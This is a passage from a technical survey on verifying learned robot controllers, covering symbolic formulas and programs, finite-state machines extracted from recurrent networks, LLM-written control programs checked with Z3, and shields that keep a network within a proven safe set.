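with an adjustment to the angle if the pendulum makes full turns. Moving everything to one side gives a single equation $G(x) = 0$ for the whole loop. The simulated run supplies an approximate solution $\bar x$. The proof then considers the map $T(x) = x - A\,G(x)$, where $A$ is approximately the inverse of the derivative of $G$ at $\bar x$. This is nearly a step of Newton's method, and any $x$ that $T$ leaves unchanged is an exact loop.

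The computer calculates three bounds near $\bar x$: $Y$ for how far $T$ moves the approximate solution, and $Z_0$ and $Z_2$ for how much of the distance between two nearby points can remain after applying $T$. If $Z_0 + Z_2 < 1$, then $T$ pulls points together, and an exact loop lies within

$$\frac{Y}{1 - Z_0 - Z_2}$$

of $\bar x$, provided that this distance is no larger than the region in which the bounds hold. For example, if $Y$ is $10^{-10}$ and the other two add up to 0.5, there is an exact loop within $2 \times 10^{-10}$ of the simulated one. The computer uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, so rounding can't invalidate the result.

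For the earlier formula, they proved that such loops exist with steps of 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.001 seconds under both schemes, and with steps of 0.05 seconds under the explicit one. Each step on these loops lowers the total by at least 0.198 points, so the total falls without limit. Under the explicit scheme, the loops at the three smallest steps all last about 1.8 seconds, which suggests that the continuous pendulum also has such a loop. The coarse steps of the training simulator may have hidden a real fault in the formula. The new formula tuned by gradients provably has a loop even in its own training simulator.

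The search also found bad trajectories for the deep network. Over 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, the worst scored −426 in the training simulator and −401 in the explicit one. Both scores are much worse than the network's average, but better than the earlier formula's worst scores of −874 and −5,391.

The comparison is less clear on the other benchmark, in which a cart must swing a pole up and balance it. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the deep network averaged 383 points under the training scheme and 381 under the other, while a formula with up to 21 operators fell from 334 to 220. For the worst-case search, the researchers added a penalty for speed and turned off the rule that ends a run when the cart leaves the track. In the semi-implicit simulator with a step of 0.005 seconds, the network's worst run scored about −396,000 and the formula's about −11,000. The researchers also proved that the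 network has loops in which the pole sways slightly near upright. They could not prove the scores of its worst runs because the intervals grew too wide over so many steps of such a large network.

Cyranka and colleagues conjecture that controllers become more robust as their number of parameters grows. Average scores support this, but they cover only a handful of controllers on two small problems, with two and four state variables. The worst runs fit the pattern less well, since on the cart a 25-unit network had a far worse run than the formula in the semi-implicit simulator at both step sizes. Neither the pendulum results nor the driving experiments show that being symbolic makes a controller robust or fragile. The two seem to contradict each other, because in driving the program was the controller that coped with new conditions. But the driving experiments tested new tracks and broken sensors,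 while the pendulum tests changed the integration scheme.

### Putting the verifier inside the search

A formula with a hidden loop is less of a concern if the search accepts only controllers it can prove correct. Wang and Zhu (2023) built such a search, called VEL, in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*. VEL starts with a program learned directly through reinforcement learning, without a neural oracle. Qiu and Zhu (2022) had already shown that this was possible in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*. VEL is therefore an alternative to translation, although its verification loop could in principle also start from a translated program.

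One of their examples is an oscillator that has to reach a small target region while avoiding an obstacle. Its two state variables follow $\dot x_1 = x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = (1 - x_1^2)x_2 - x_1 + u$, and the initial program is:

- If $28.33x_1 + 4.23x_2 + 4.16 \ge 0$, then $u = 6.79x_1 - 8.56x_2 + 0.35$.
- Otherwise, $u = 11.01x_1 - 13.50x_2 + 8.71$.

The "otherwise" formula steers the system around the obstacle, and the other formula takes it to the target. The program succeeded in extensive simulations, but the verifier couldn't prove that it always would, because its enclosure of the reachable set had grown larger than the target by the end of the run.

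VEL measures how far the verifier's enclosures are from satisfying the specification, rather than relying on counterexamples, because verification can fail even when no real trajectory does. If a pendulum's angle must stay below 90 degrees and the enclosure extends to 95, the loss is 5, even if no real pendulum would go beyond 88. The loss for a whole run is the largest violation by any enclosure along the way, including any failure of the last one to fit inside the target, so a loss of zero proves that the controller meets the specification.

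The verifier is ordinary software and gives no gradients, so VEL estimates them by trial. If $c$ contains all the program's constants, it draws random changes $z_1, \dots, z_N$, applies a small multiple $\nu$ of each in both directions, and compares the losses:

$$\nabla L(c) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{L(c + \nu z_k) - L(c - \nu z_k)}{\nu}\, z_k.$$

The method then adjusts the constants to reduce the loss and runs the verifier again. This can remove actual faults, and it can also change a controller that was already safe into one that the verifier can prove safe. The loss isn't guaranteed to reach zero.

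Wang and Zhu obtained a proven program on all 14 of their benchmarks. Seven of the initial programs passed verification on the first attempt, and the other seven needed the loop, which took between two seconds and a little over three minutes. Checking the final program took less than ten seconds in twelve cases, including the cart-pole. Two tools for neural controllers could not verify a cart-pole network with two layers of 64 units. The researchers say they did not intend a contest between tools. Network verifiers have also improved since then.

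These proofs cover the continuous motion between control steps, so they don't depend on a simulator's integration scheme, but they apply only to runs that begin in a specified starting set. For the pendulum, Wang and Zhu proved that every run starting with an angle and velocity between −0.1 and 0.1 stays within 90 degrees of upright and returns to the starting set by the end of the episode, so repeating the argument extends the guarantee to unlimited time. Some of the loops that Cyranka and colleagues found pass through angles of about 0.7 radians, far outside such a set, so a proof like Wang and Zhu's would not rule them out.

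There is also a difference between the program on the page and the one in the proof. To avoid sudden jumps, VEL replaces each "if" with a weighted average of its two branches:

$$u = \sigma(B)\,u_{\text{then}} + (1 - \sigma(B))\,u_{\text{else}}, \qquad \sigma(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-B}},$$

where $B$ is the left side of the test. Far from the boundary, this is almost the same as choosing one branch. At the centre of the oscillator's target, where both variables are zero, $B$ is 4.16 and the "otherwise" branch still has a weight of about 1.5%. The blended controller outputs 0.48, whereas someone reading the program as written would expect 0.35. The robot has to run the blended version for the proof to apply.

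Zhu and colleagues also combine program search with verification, but their program serves as a shield while the network usually stays in control.

### Programs proposed by language models

Language models can write control programs in a general-purpose language, so the engineer no longer has to design a special language or a sketch. Most of this work does not translate a neural controller. The model writes a program, a simulator tests it, and the model uses the results to write a better one. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also gives the model images of the controller's behaviour to help it identify patterns of failure. In tests on two standard control tasks, its programs performed about as well as networks trained with PPO, but the tests do not prove that they always will.

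Language models choose the structure of a program more easily than its constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) argues that earlier methods had the model generate both, which made the search inefficient. In its method, the language model writes the structure and a numerical optimiser tunes the constants. NDPS and the method used to find the pendulum formulas also handle structure and constants separately.

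In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) went further and checked 174 generated programs with a solver. The task was simulated steel rolling, which has the same structure as a robot control task. A mill squeezes a hot slab in repeated passes until it reaches a target thickness. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, wrote the programs in Python and revised them after seeing detailed results from eight simulated jobs. The best program scored 55.5 on those jobs, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand.

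The Z3 solver proved for all 174 programs that the controller never commands a thickness below the slab's target, a reduction per pass above the limit, or a negative reduction. For 98 programs, it also proved that the waiting time changes consistently with the steel's grain size. It proved that the rolling speed changes consistently with force for 45 programs and found counterexamples for two others. For everything else, the researchers relied on 207 test inputs per program. The median check took 0.05 seconds, fast enough to run on every candidate during the search.

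The three proofs cover what the program requests, as do the bounds that Verma and colleagues proved for their driving program. They don't cover how those requests affect the mill. In 81 simulated jobs, the best program exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four for the handwritten controller.

The best program also failed to finish five of 42 jobs outside the range used in the search. In one, it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm but stalled at 5.400015 mm. The largest reduction allowed was 3.4 mm, so the slab was too thick for the finishing rule by 0.000015 mm. The program fell back on another rule, which set a reduction of 0.5 mm, but the simulator ignores any reduction below 1 mm. The slab stayed the same thickness, so the program repeated the command until time ran out. Like the pendulum loops, this run never reaches its goal but violates none of the three safety properties.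 Siboni and colleagues point out that a one-line specification would have caught the fault by requiring a reduction of at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass.

The program was readable before it stalled, but the fault depends on a rounding error that isn't visible in the code. The code is also harder to read than it looks. In the best program, a comment on one branch describes a cautious strategy that splits the last reduction into two passes, but that branch never runs because an earlier rule always applies first.

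An early version of the checking software wrongly reported that 22 programs violated safety or output limits. It also produced invalid proofs for 63 programs, including the best one, that a thicker slab never leads to a smaller reduction. The translator couldn't convert some of the code for Z3 and had kept an old value in its place, so Z3 was checking a constant. After the researchers fixed this, Z3 could no longer prove the property for any of the 174 programs, and random tests found violations in 13.

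## Translating controllers with memory into state machines

Most of the trees, formulas and programs described so far choose an action using only the current sensor readings. The driving program also used the last five readings, but a robot may need to remember events from much longer ago. A state machine can store that information indefinitely.

### A robot that must remember what it holds

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parts from a shelf to a workbench and has no sensor in its gripper. From either place, a one-way corridor leads the robot back to the same junction, where it turns right for the shelf or left for the bench. The camera shows the same view of the junction whether or not the robot is holding a part, so the current image isn't enough to choose a direction. Two memory states solve the problem:

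| Observation | Memory: empty | Memory: holding |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Drive on | Drive on |
| Junction | Turn right | Turn left |
| Shelf | Grip a part, switch to "holding" | Never happens |
| Bench | Never happens | Release the part, switch to "empty" |

This is a finite-state controller. The task is a small partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which several states can produce the same observation.

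A recurrent network can learn the same behaviour, but its memory is a vector $h$ of real numbers. At each step, it chooses an action from $h$ and then updates $h$ using features $f$ of the current observation:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t).$$

A number in this vector might drift from 0.81 to 0.79 along the corridor and still mean "holding". A model checker has to explore the states of the robot and the controller together, and continuous memory makes the number of states infinite. On a computer the number is finite, but 32 memory units stored as 32-bit numbers have up to $2^{1024}$ combinations of values. Solvers can also encode a recurrent network directly, but Carr and colleagues object that these methods scale exponentially with the number of variables and work only for ReLU units. The most common recurrent units use smooth functions.

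### Rounding the memory to a finite code

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, make the memory finite by forcing it through a code:

1. They run the trained network and record its memory vectors and observation features.
2. For each of the two, they train a small network that compresses a vector into a code of −1s, 0s and 1s and then reconstructs the vector from the code.
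3. They insert these networks into the controller, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through a code. If performance drops, they train the controller further to match the original's action probabilities.
4. They run the new controller and record every transition in a table. Each distinct memory code becomes a state.
5. A standard algorithm merges states that are equivalent.

On test problems with a known smallest machine, the method usually recovered that machine exactly, but the result could depend on the length of the code. For one test language, a 16-unit code produced a machine with the correct four states, while an 8-unit code produced one with 115 states and 96% accuracy.

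The machines for Atari games were often small too. A 64-unit code allows $3^{64}$ memory states, but the Pong controller used only about 380. The last step reduced these to three or four without lowering the controller's score. The machine for Bowling had only one observation symbol, so the controller ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of actions.

### When two memories become one

Rounding can also merge states that a robot needs to keep apart. Suppose one unit in the delivery robot's memory is 0.3 when it holds a part and −0.3 when it doesn't. Both values round to 0, so the extracted controller has a single rule for the junction, such as "turn left". The robot starts empty, visits the bench, returns empty and turns left again, so it never delivers anything.

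A step-by-step comparison barely reflects this failure. If each trip takes 50 steps, the original network makes one empty trip and one loaded trip every 100 steps. On a recording of that run, the merged controller chooses a different action only once every 100 steps, at the junction on the empty trip, so its fidelity is 99%. The robot would still deliver nothing if trips were ten times as long, but the controller's fidelity would rise to 99.9%.

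Koul and colleagues saw a similar failure in Breakout. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The extracted controller didn't press it, and the game timed out. The best extracted controller scored 423, compared with 773 for the original network. They attribute the lower score to poor reconstruction of rare parts of the game.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the final merging step can combine situations that look completely different to a person, which makes the small machine hard to interpret. They instead kept the large machine, collapsed chains of states that involve no decision, and cut branches whose removal didn't noticeably lower the score. For the cart-pole, this left four states and a perfect score of 500. The machine mostly alternates between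 a "push left" state and a "push right" state, and switches from left to right when the pole's angular velocity rises above a threshold.

Lunar Lander, in which a craft has to land using three thrusters, was much harder. One of its machines had 1,389 states, and 230 decision points remained after pruning. Merging reduced that machine to 19 states, but its score fell from 205 to 147, although equivalent machines should score the same. A likely reason is that the table has gaps for combinations of state and observation that never came up in the recorded runs, and the merging algorithm can fill those gaps in whatever way gives the smallest machine.

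Danesh and colleagues also had trouble with Atari games that included randomness, because different episodes produced largely separate sets of states. This is a concern for real robots, since no two runs are identical.

### Learning a machine by asking questions

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite automaton through two kinds of query, so it doesn't need a code fixed in advance. The networks in the paper read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it. For the delivery robot, "accept" could mean turning left after a sequence of observations.

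A membership query tests whether the network accepts a given sequence, which takes one run. From a few such queries, L\* might construct a one-state automaton that never turns left. An equivalence query then checks whether the automaton matches the network on every sequence and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. Here, "shelf, corridor, junction" is a counterexample because the network turns left at the junction. L\* can then add "junction" to its list of test endings. Two histories share a state only if their answers match for every ending on the list, so L\* separates a history that includes a visit to the shelf from one that doesn't, a distinction that rounding lost.

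Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a recurrent network exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer. They compare the automaton L\* proposes with a second one, which they build by dividing the network's memory space into regions, starting with a single region. When the two automata disagree about a sequence, the researchers run the network on it. If L\*'s automaton was wrong, the sequence becomes a counterexample. Otherwise, they split a region. The search ends when the two automata agree, but this doesn't guarantee that either matches the network.

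The method worked well on networks that had learned simple languages. For languages with ten-state automata, it usually found 10 or 11 states, even in networks with 500 units per layer, and the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences. Each extraction had a 30-second time limit.

The method was also good at finding faults in networks. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the method couldn't extract a useful automaton from this network. The last one it proposed had 134 states and was little better than chance on the training examples. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) merges states instead of splitting them, and reports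 faithful automata for all seven languages of a standard benchmark.

These automata classify sequences, but a controller's machine has to produce actions. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) extracts machines that do this. One of its two methods applies Alergia, an automaton-learning algorithm, to recorded observations and actions. Both methods match the network as closely as possible on sampled runs, so the machine could still leave out a rare but essential decision, unnoticed unless someone verifies it.

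### From a recurrent network to a model checker

Carr and colleagues extract a finite-state controller with a version of Koul's rounding method, combine it with a POMDP, and pass the result to PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities. Their temporal-logic specifications can include a probability, as in

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.9}(\neg X \;\mathcal{U}\; a),$$

which requires the robot to reach $a$ without first encountering $X$, with a probability of at least 0.9. For the delivery robot, let $a$ be a delivery, and let $X$ be arriving at the shelf with a part already in the gripper.

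Suppose the merged controller chooses left or right at random, with equal probability. Its fidelity is still 99% on average. Let $p_E$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of meeting the requirement from the junction when the robot is empty and when it is holding a part. A loaded robot succeeds if it turns left and fails if it turns right. An empty robot picks up a part if it turns right, and otherwise comes back empty and tries again. So

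$$p_H = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0, \qquad p_E = \tfrac12\,p_H + \tfrac12\,p_E,$$

and both probabilities are 0.5. The controller fails the specification, while the original two-state controller succeeds with probability 1. PRISM solves equations of this kind for every state in the model, so a rare decision counts for as much as its consequences.

When a controller fails, it may need more memory states, or the network may need more training. Carr and colleagues decide which by examining the states critical to the failure and measuring the entropy of the action probabilities there, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the controller always turns left, the entropy is 0, and they allow a longer code with more memory states. If it chooses evenly among its actions, the entropy is 1, and they retrain the network on examples from a policy that can see the full state. This rule could give the wrong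 answer for the delivery robot, because rounding two memories to the same code might itself cause the even choice. The controller would then need more memory states rather than more training.

They tested the method on navigation tasks in simulated grids. In the maze and grid tasks, the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. In the navigation task, it is to reach a target while avoiding obstacles, with the highest possible probability. An earlier method from the same group, in which people designed the memory by hand, serves as a comparison:

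| Task | States in the model | Memory states extracted | Extracted controller | Handmade memory | Best standard solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(5) | 23 | 3 | Cost 13.29 | 14.40 | 12.04 |
| Maze(10) | 38 | 5 | Cost 23.02 | 100.21 | Out of memory |
| Grid(5) | 25 | 9 | Cost 5.91 | 6.62 | 5.42 |
| Grid(25) | 625 | 16 | Cost 35.32 | 531.05 | Out of memory |
| Navigation(20) | 160,000 | 9 | Probability 0.98 | 0.96 | No result |

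The extraction method's main advantage is that it scales. It handled 160,000 states in a little over two hours, while the standard solvers ran out of memory on the larger tasks. On small tasks a solver can be the better choice. For Grid(5), one found a lower cost in two seconds, while extraction took 250 seconds. Extraction's costs were about 10% above the best solver's for Maze(5) and about 9% above for Grid(5), although Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of the optimum.

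The 0.98 was calculated over the whole model rather than estimated from sample runs. It means the controller fails 2% of the time. All these tasks have at most 256 possible observations, so the researchers didn't need to convert camera images or continuous sensor readings into symbols.

### Simple controllers from a robot demonstration

In *From explanation to synthesis*, Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019) worked with a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The robot had to move its gripper to four coloured blocks and a toy duck in a fixed order, and reverse the order each time it reached the duck. The task needs memory because the robot visits the same block in both directions, and the image doesn't show which block comes next.

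Burke and colleagues started from a single demonstration and assumed that it consisted of simple controllers, each of which moves the joints towards a goal position at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. They estimated the goal at each moment with a particle filter, which maintains many weighted guesses. Because there are many possible goals, they also trained a neural network to predict the robot's movements from images and joint angles. They measured which parts of an image most affected the network's predictions and favoured goals in those parts. Without this step, the particle filter failed to find sensible goals.

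The method found five controllers, one for each object, whereas a standard method needed 15 linear models for the same motion. A further step searched the sequence of controllers for loops and reversals and wrote it as a short program. This program stops after six loops because the demonstration ended there, although the handwritten program that produced the demonstration would have run forever.

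To make the program work when the objects move, the researchers trained networks to find each controller's goal in an image, and tested them on 400 new arrangements. They report that after they rearranged the blocks, the robot still visited them in the right order. The original network failed in that arrangement, and it also couldn't have performed the full task because it has no memory. The program is therefore only a loose translation of the network. It reproduces the demonstration, and the network mainly helped to locate the goals.

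In another experiment, the PR2 took apart a tower of blocks and rebuilt it elsewhere. The method divided the demonstration into a simple sequence of 15 controllers. It treated placing a block at each height as a different action, so the program didn't capture the repetition that a person would notice first. Burke and colleagues argue that their programs make verification easier, but they didn't prove any properties of those programs.

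Later work still uses a simple controller for each stage of a task. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2020 method that learns a state machine from a teacher policy, with a separate action function for each memory state. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) says one reason to learn state machines from robot data is that they support formal verification.

### Whether a network has one finite description

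In the 1990s, Kolen's *Fool's Gold* objected that an extracted state machine may reflect the extraction method more than the network. One of his examples is a network with three memory units and two possible outputs, which he started from a thousand memory vectors within 0.01 of one another. By the seventh step, the vectors fell on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole range that the network can reach. Two memory vectors belong to the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. In a network like this, vectors in any region, however small, will eventually lead to different outputs, so the region cannot be a single state.

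His other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes down whether it is on the left or the right. The records from many wheels turning at different speeds form a language that a context-free grammar can describe. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language needs a more powerful grammar, although the wheels haven't changed.

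An extracted state machine may describe its network accurately, but some networks may have no accurate finite description. Wiles, Blair and Bodén note in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can reliably represent the states of a finite automaton as regions of their memory. The paper also shows networks learning languages that no finite automaton can process.

The Pong results illustrate the problem for interpretation. Koul and colleagues concluded that their controller needed no memory, because the current observation determined every action. Danesh and colleagues trained Pong controllers in the same way and found that theirs could win every point without using the screen. In a game without randomness, the same screens appear in the same order every time, so a rule based on the screen and a rule based on elapsed time can produce identical play.

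The best reply to Kolen comes from his own conclusion. If an engineer uses the network only to obtain a finite-state machine and then discards the network, its dynamics may not matter. PRISM's result for an extracted controller depends on that controller and the task model, not on how faithfully the controller describes the network. Two ways of rounding might produce different machines that could both meet the specification. This reply works for verification as long as the robot runs the extracted machine, but it doesn't help someone who wants the machine to explain how the network makes its decisions.

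## What a proof about the translated controller says about the robot

A proof about a translated controller applies to a robot that runs that controller. It does not apply to the original network because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the network may behave in ways that the simpler translation does not capture. An engineer can run the translated controller instead of the network, prove a limit on how much the two differ, or keep the network and let the translated controller overrule it.

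The robot on a line shows how a rare disagreement can matter. The formula $u = -0.6x$ keeps the robot within 1 of its target. Suppose the robot instead runs a network whose output differs from the formula by $e$. Then

$$x' = 0.5x + e + w, \qquad |x'| \le 0.6 + |e|,$$

and the interval from −1 to 1 is still invariant if $|e|$ never exceeds 0.4. Now suppose that the network matches the formula perfectly except when $x$ is above 0.998, where its correction is too weak by 0.5. Those states make up 0.1% of the interval, so the average error is only 0.0005. But a robot that starts at 1 can move to $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1$, which violates the specification. No average, however small, can replace a bound on the worst case.

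The drone controllers in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have the same problem on a larger scale. The drones move on a simulated 20-by-20 grid for up to 200 steps. The extracted trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test states, and the PRISM model checker calculated a collision probability of 0.3%, below the 1% limit. But in the worst case, every disagreement between a tree and its network causes a collision. A 2.1% chance of disagreement at each of 200 steps adds up to 420%, so this argument gives no useful bound on the networks' collision probability.

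The paper therefore tests the networks in simulation, where their results differ from the model checker's by less than 0.6 percentage points. This evidence is useful but statistical, and anyone could run the same simulations without extracting a tree. The model-checking result is also less certain than it looks, because the method considers the drones in pairs and estimates from recorded runs how the others behave. For seven drones, the paper calculates that errors in these estimates could add 1.68 percentage points to the collision probability. It still concludes that the total would stay well below 1%, which is impossible if the errors alone add more than that.

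### Running the symbolic controller

The simplest solution is to run the translated controller on the robot instead of the network, but it usually performs worse. Zhu and colleagues compared programs with shielded networks on 15 simulated systems, and the programs took more steps to settle on all 15. The difference was tiny for a DC motor (12.2 steps against 11.9), but the cart-pole took about 19 seconds instead of 7, and a self-driving car needed three and a half times as many steps.

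The loss could be larger for a robot with legs. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which a linear controller could make a robot stand up but couldn't learn an efficient walking gait.

Their programs also have no action for states outside the region that the proof covers, and end there with the command "abort". If an unexpectedly strong gust pushes the robot out of that region, the robot still has to do something, so the engineer must add a response for which there is no proof.

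### Bounding the difference from the network

If the proof tolerates errors of up to 0.4, an engineer can keep the network by showing that it never differs from the formula by more than that. Testing alone can't show this, because there are infinitely many states between the tested ones. The engineer also needs a limit on how quickly the difference can change. If the difference has Lipschitz constant $L$, it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two states.

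Suppose that $L$ is 10 and the engineer divides the interval into cells 0.07 wide. Every state is then within 0.035 of the centre of a cell. If the error is at most 0.05 at every centre, it is at most

$$0.05 + 10 \times 0.035 = 0.40$$

everywhere. Since the interval has length 2, 29 cells are enough. With six state variables, each with the same range and cell width, the number rises to $29^6$, or about $5.9 \times 10^8$. A smoother difference reduces the number dramatically. If $L$ were 1, the cells could be 0.7 wide, and six variables would need only $3^6 = 729$ of them.

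Random sampling avoids this growth but gives a weaker guarantee. If an engineer tests 3,000 random states and finds no error above 0.4, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that such errors occur in less than 0.1% of states. The faulty network from the beginning of this section would pass that test about one time in twenty.

Engineers already use error bounds of this kind when they replace model predictive control (MPC) with a neural network. At every control step, an MPC controller plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first action. This often takes too much computation for a small onboard computer, so engineers train a network to imitate the MPC controller. Here the network is the copy rather than the original, but the difference between the two controllers is the same either way.

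The closed loop is stable if the network's error is smaller than the input disturbance that the MPC controller can tolerate. This main condition appears in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), which checks the error statistically. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the statistical check with a training process designed to keep the error within a chosen bound. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) derives the bound from Lipschitz constants and from how densely the training data cover the state space, and also allows MPC controllers that have no single Lipschitz constant for all states.

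The MPC controller has to leave room for the network's errors from the start. If the network's error is at most $\varepsilon$, Alsmeier and colleagues keep the planned state $n$ steps ahead at least

$$\frac{L_x^n - 1}{L_x - 1}\, L_u\, \varepsilon$$

away from the limits, where $L_x$ and $L_u$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics with respect to the state and the action. For the robot on a line, $L_x$ is 1.1 and $L_u$ is 1. An error of 0.05 then requires a margin of 0.80 ten steps ahead, so the plan may use only the positions within 0.20 of the target. The margin grows this fast because the calculation leaves out the corrections that the controller will make along the way. As Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge, in extreme cases no plan may satisfy the tightened limits. They tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, and not on a robot.

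Decision trees are a poor fit for this approach. A tree's output jumps at each threshold, so if the network's output is smooth, the difference between them jumps too and has no Lipschitz constant. An engineer can avoid this by checking each leaf separately, where the tree's output is a constant or a simple formula. That doesn't help if both controllers choose between pushes of −1 and +1. Any disagreement then has size 2, even if it occurs only in a thin strip where the tree's threshold is slightly misplaced. The proof would have to show that either push is safe throughout that strip.

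### Keeping the network and adding a shield

A shield lets the network differ from the symbolic controller as much as it likes, provided that the robot stays inside the proven set. Let $f$ be the network, $g$ the symbolic controller and $\varphi$ an inductive invariant for $g$. At each step, the shielded controller chooses

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if every possible next state lies in } \varphi, \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

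If the robot starts in $\varphi$, it stays there. It takes the network's action only if the check shows that this action keeps it in $\varphi$. Otherwise, it takes the symbolic controller's action, which is already proven to keep it there.

For the robot on a line, the possible next positions lie within 0.1 of $1.1x + u$. At $x = 0.5$, the formula gives −0.3, but the shield accepts any action between −1.45 and 0.35. At $x = 0.95$, the action must be −0.145 or lower. If the network outputs −0.1, the robot could reach 1.045, so the shield applies the formula's −0.57 instead.

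Zhu and colleagues build the program and its invariant in a loop:

1. The user supplies the general form of the program, usually a weighted sum of the state variables.
2. The search starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them by trial in simulation, much as VEL does. It favours programs whose actions are close to the network's, with a large penalty for unsafe states.
3. A solver looks for a polynomial barrier function that proves the program safe. If it finds none, the method halves the region of starting states around a chosen point and tries again.
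4. Once a proof succeeds, the method looks for a starting state outside the resulting invariant. This state is the counterexample, and the method finds another program for the region around it.
5. When the invariants together cover every starting state, the programs become branches of one larger program.

One example is an oscillator with $\dot x = y$ and $\dot y = -0.6y - x - x^3 + a$, where $a$ is the control input. It starts with $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5 and $y$ between −2 and 2, and the absolute values of $x$ and $y$ must both stay below 5. The invariant for the first program, $a = 0.39x - 1.41y$, does not cover some starting states, including $x = 2.249$, $y = 2$. The method uses that counterexample to find a second program, $a = 0.88x - 2.34y$, and the two invariants together cover all the starting states. This search may never finish, because the regions can keep shrinking, but it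 succeeded on every system in the experiments.

The network also helped find programs that direct training missed. For a pendulum whose control action had to stay between −1 and 1, neither reinforcement learning nor random search produced a safe linear program. The researchers found one quickly by using the network as an oracle.

They ran each controller 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. In the hardest version of the pendulum task, with a limit of 23 degrees, the network alone failed in 60 runs. The shielded network never failed, and the program took over only 65 times in five million decisions. Some of the other results were less tidy:

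| System | State variables | Failures of the network alone | Interventions by the shield | Added running time | Steps to settle, shielded network and program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 and 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 and 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 and 513.6 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 and 55.4 |
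| Oscillator with a filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 and 1,135.3 |

The shield can intervene far more often than the network would fail. In the platoon, the network often output another unsafe action right after a correction, so the program had to intervene several times in a row. On the 18-variable oscillator, about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues attribute these to the penalty for unsafe states, which made the program behave less like the network.

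On seven of the 15 systems, the network never failed and the shield never acted. On those systems, the shield increased the running time by 2% to 9% but provided a guarantee that the tests alone couldn't.

A more detailed invariant can reduce interventions but takes longer to evaluate. For the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from four to eight cut interventions by about 4% and raised the added running time from 7% to 27%. The intervention counts are not entirely consistent. This comparison lists 40,542 for the pendulum at degree four, and the paper doesn't explain why this is so much higher than 65.

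An engineer can also check in advance whether a network would ever need a shield. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) first derives a symbolic condition that every safe action must meet, then uses verification tools to check whether the network always meets it. This took between 47 and 300 seconds for an adaptive cruise controller. The method couldn't prove that one larger network was safe in a certain region, but an emergency-braking controller could take over there. The guarantee holds for a trip of any length because the tool checks the network's output for each state rather than tracking the car over time.

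### Improving the shield during training

Zhu and co-workers build their shield only after training, so it can't protect a robot while it learns by trial and error. A shield that an engineer builds before training can, but it may be so restrictive that the network never tries the best actions. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, avoid this by improving the shield between rounds of learning. Their method, REVEL, starts with a simple safe controller written by an engineer and alternates between symbolic and neural forms. Reinforcement learning improves the neural version while the symbolic one serves as the shield. The shield and its invariant don't change during this phase, so the robot is safe whatever action the network outputs. REVEL then translates the improved behaviour into a new shield and proves it safe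 before the next round.

The symbolic controllers are piecewise linear. To make a controller more expressive, REVEL splits one of its regions in two and fits a linear formula to the network's behaviour in each part. Before fitting, it proves that a range of coefficients is safe. It then keeps the fitted coefficients inside that range, so the verifier never has to analyse the network.

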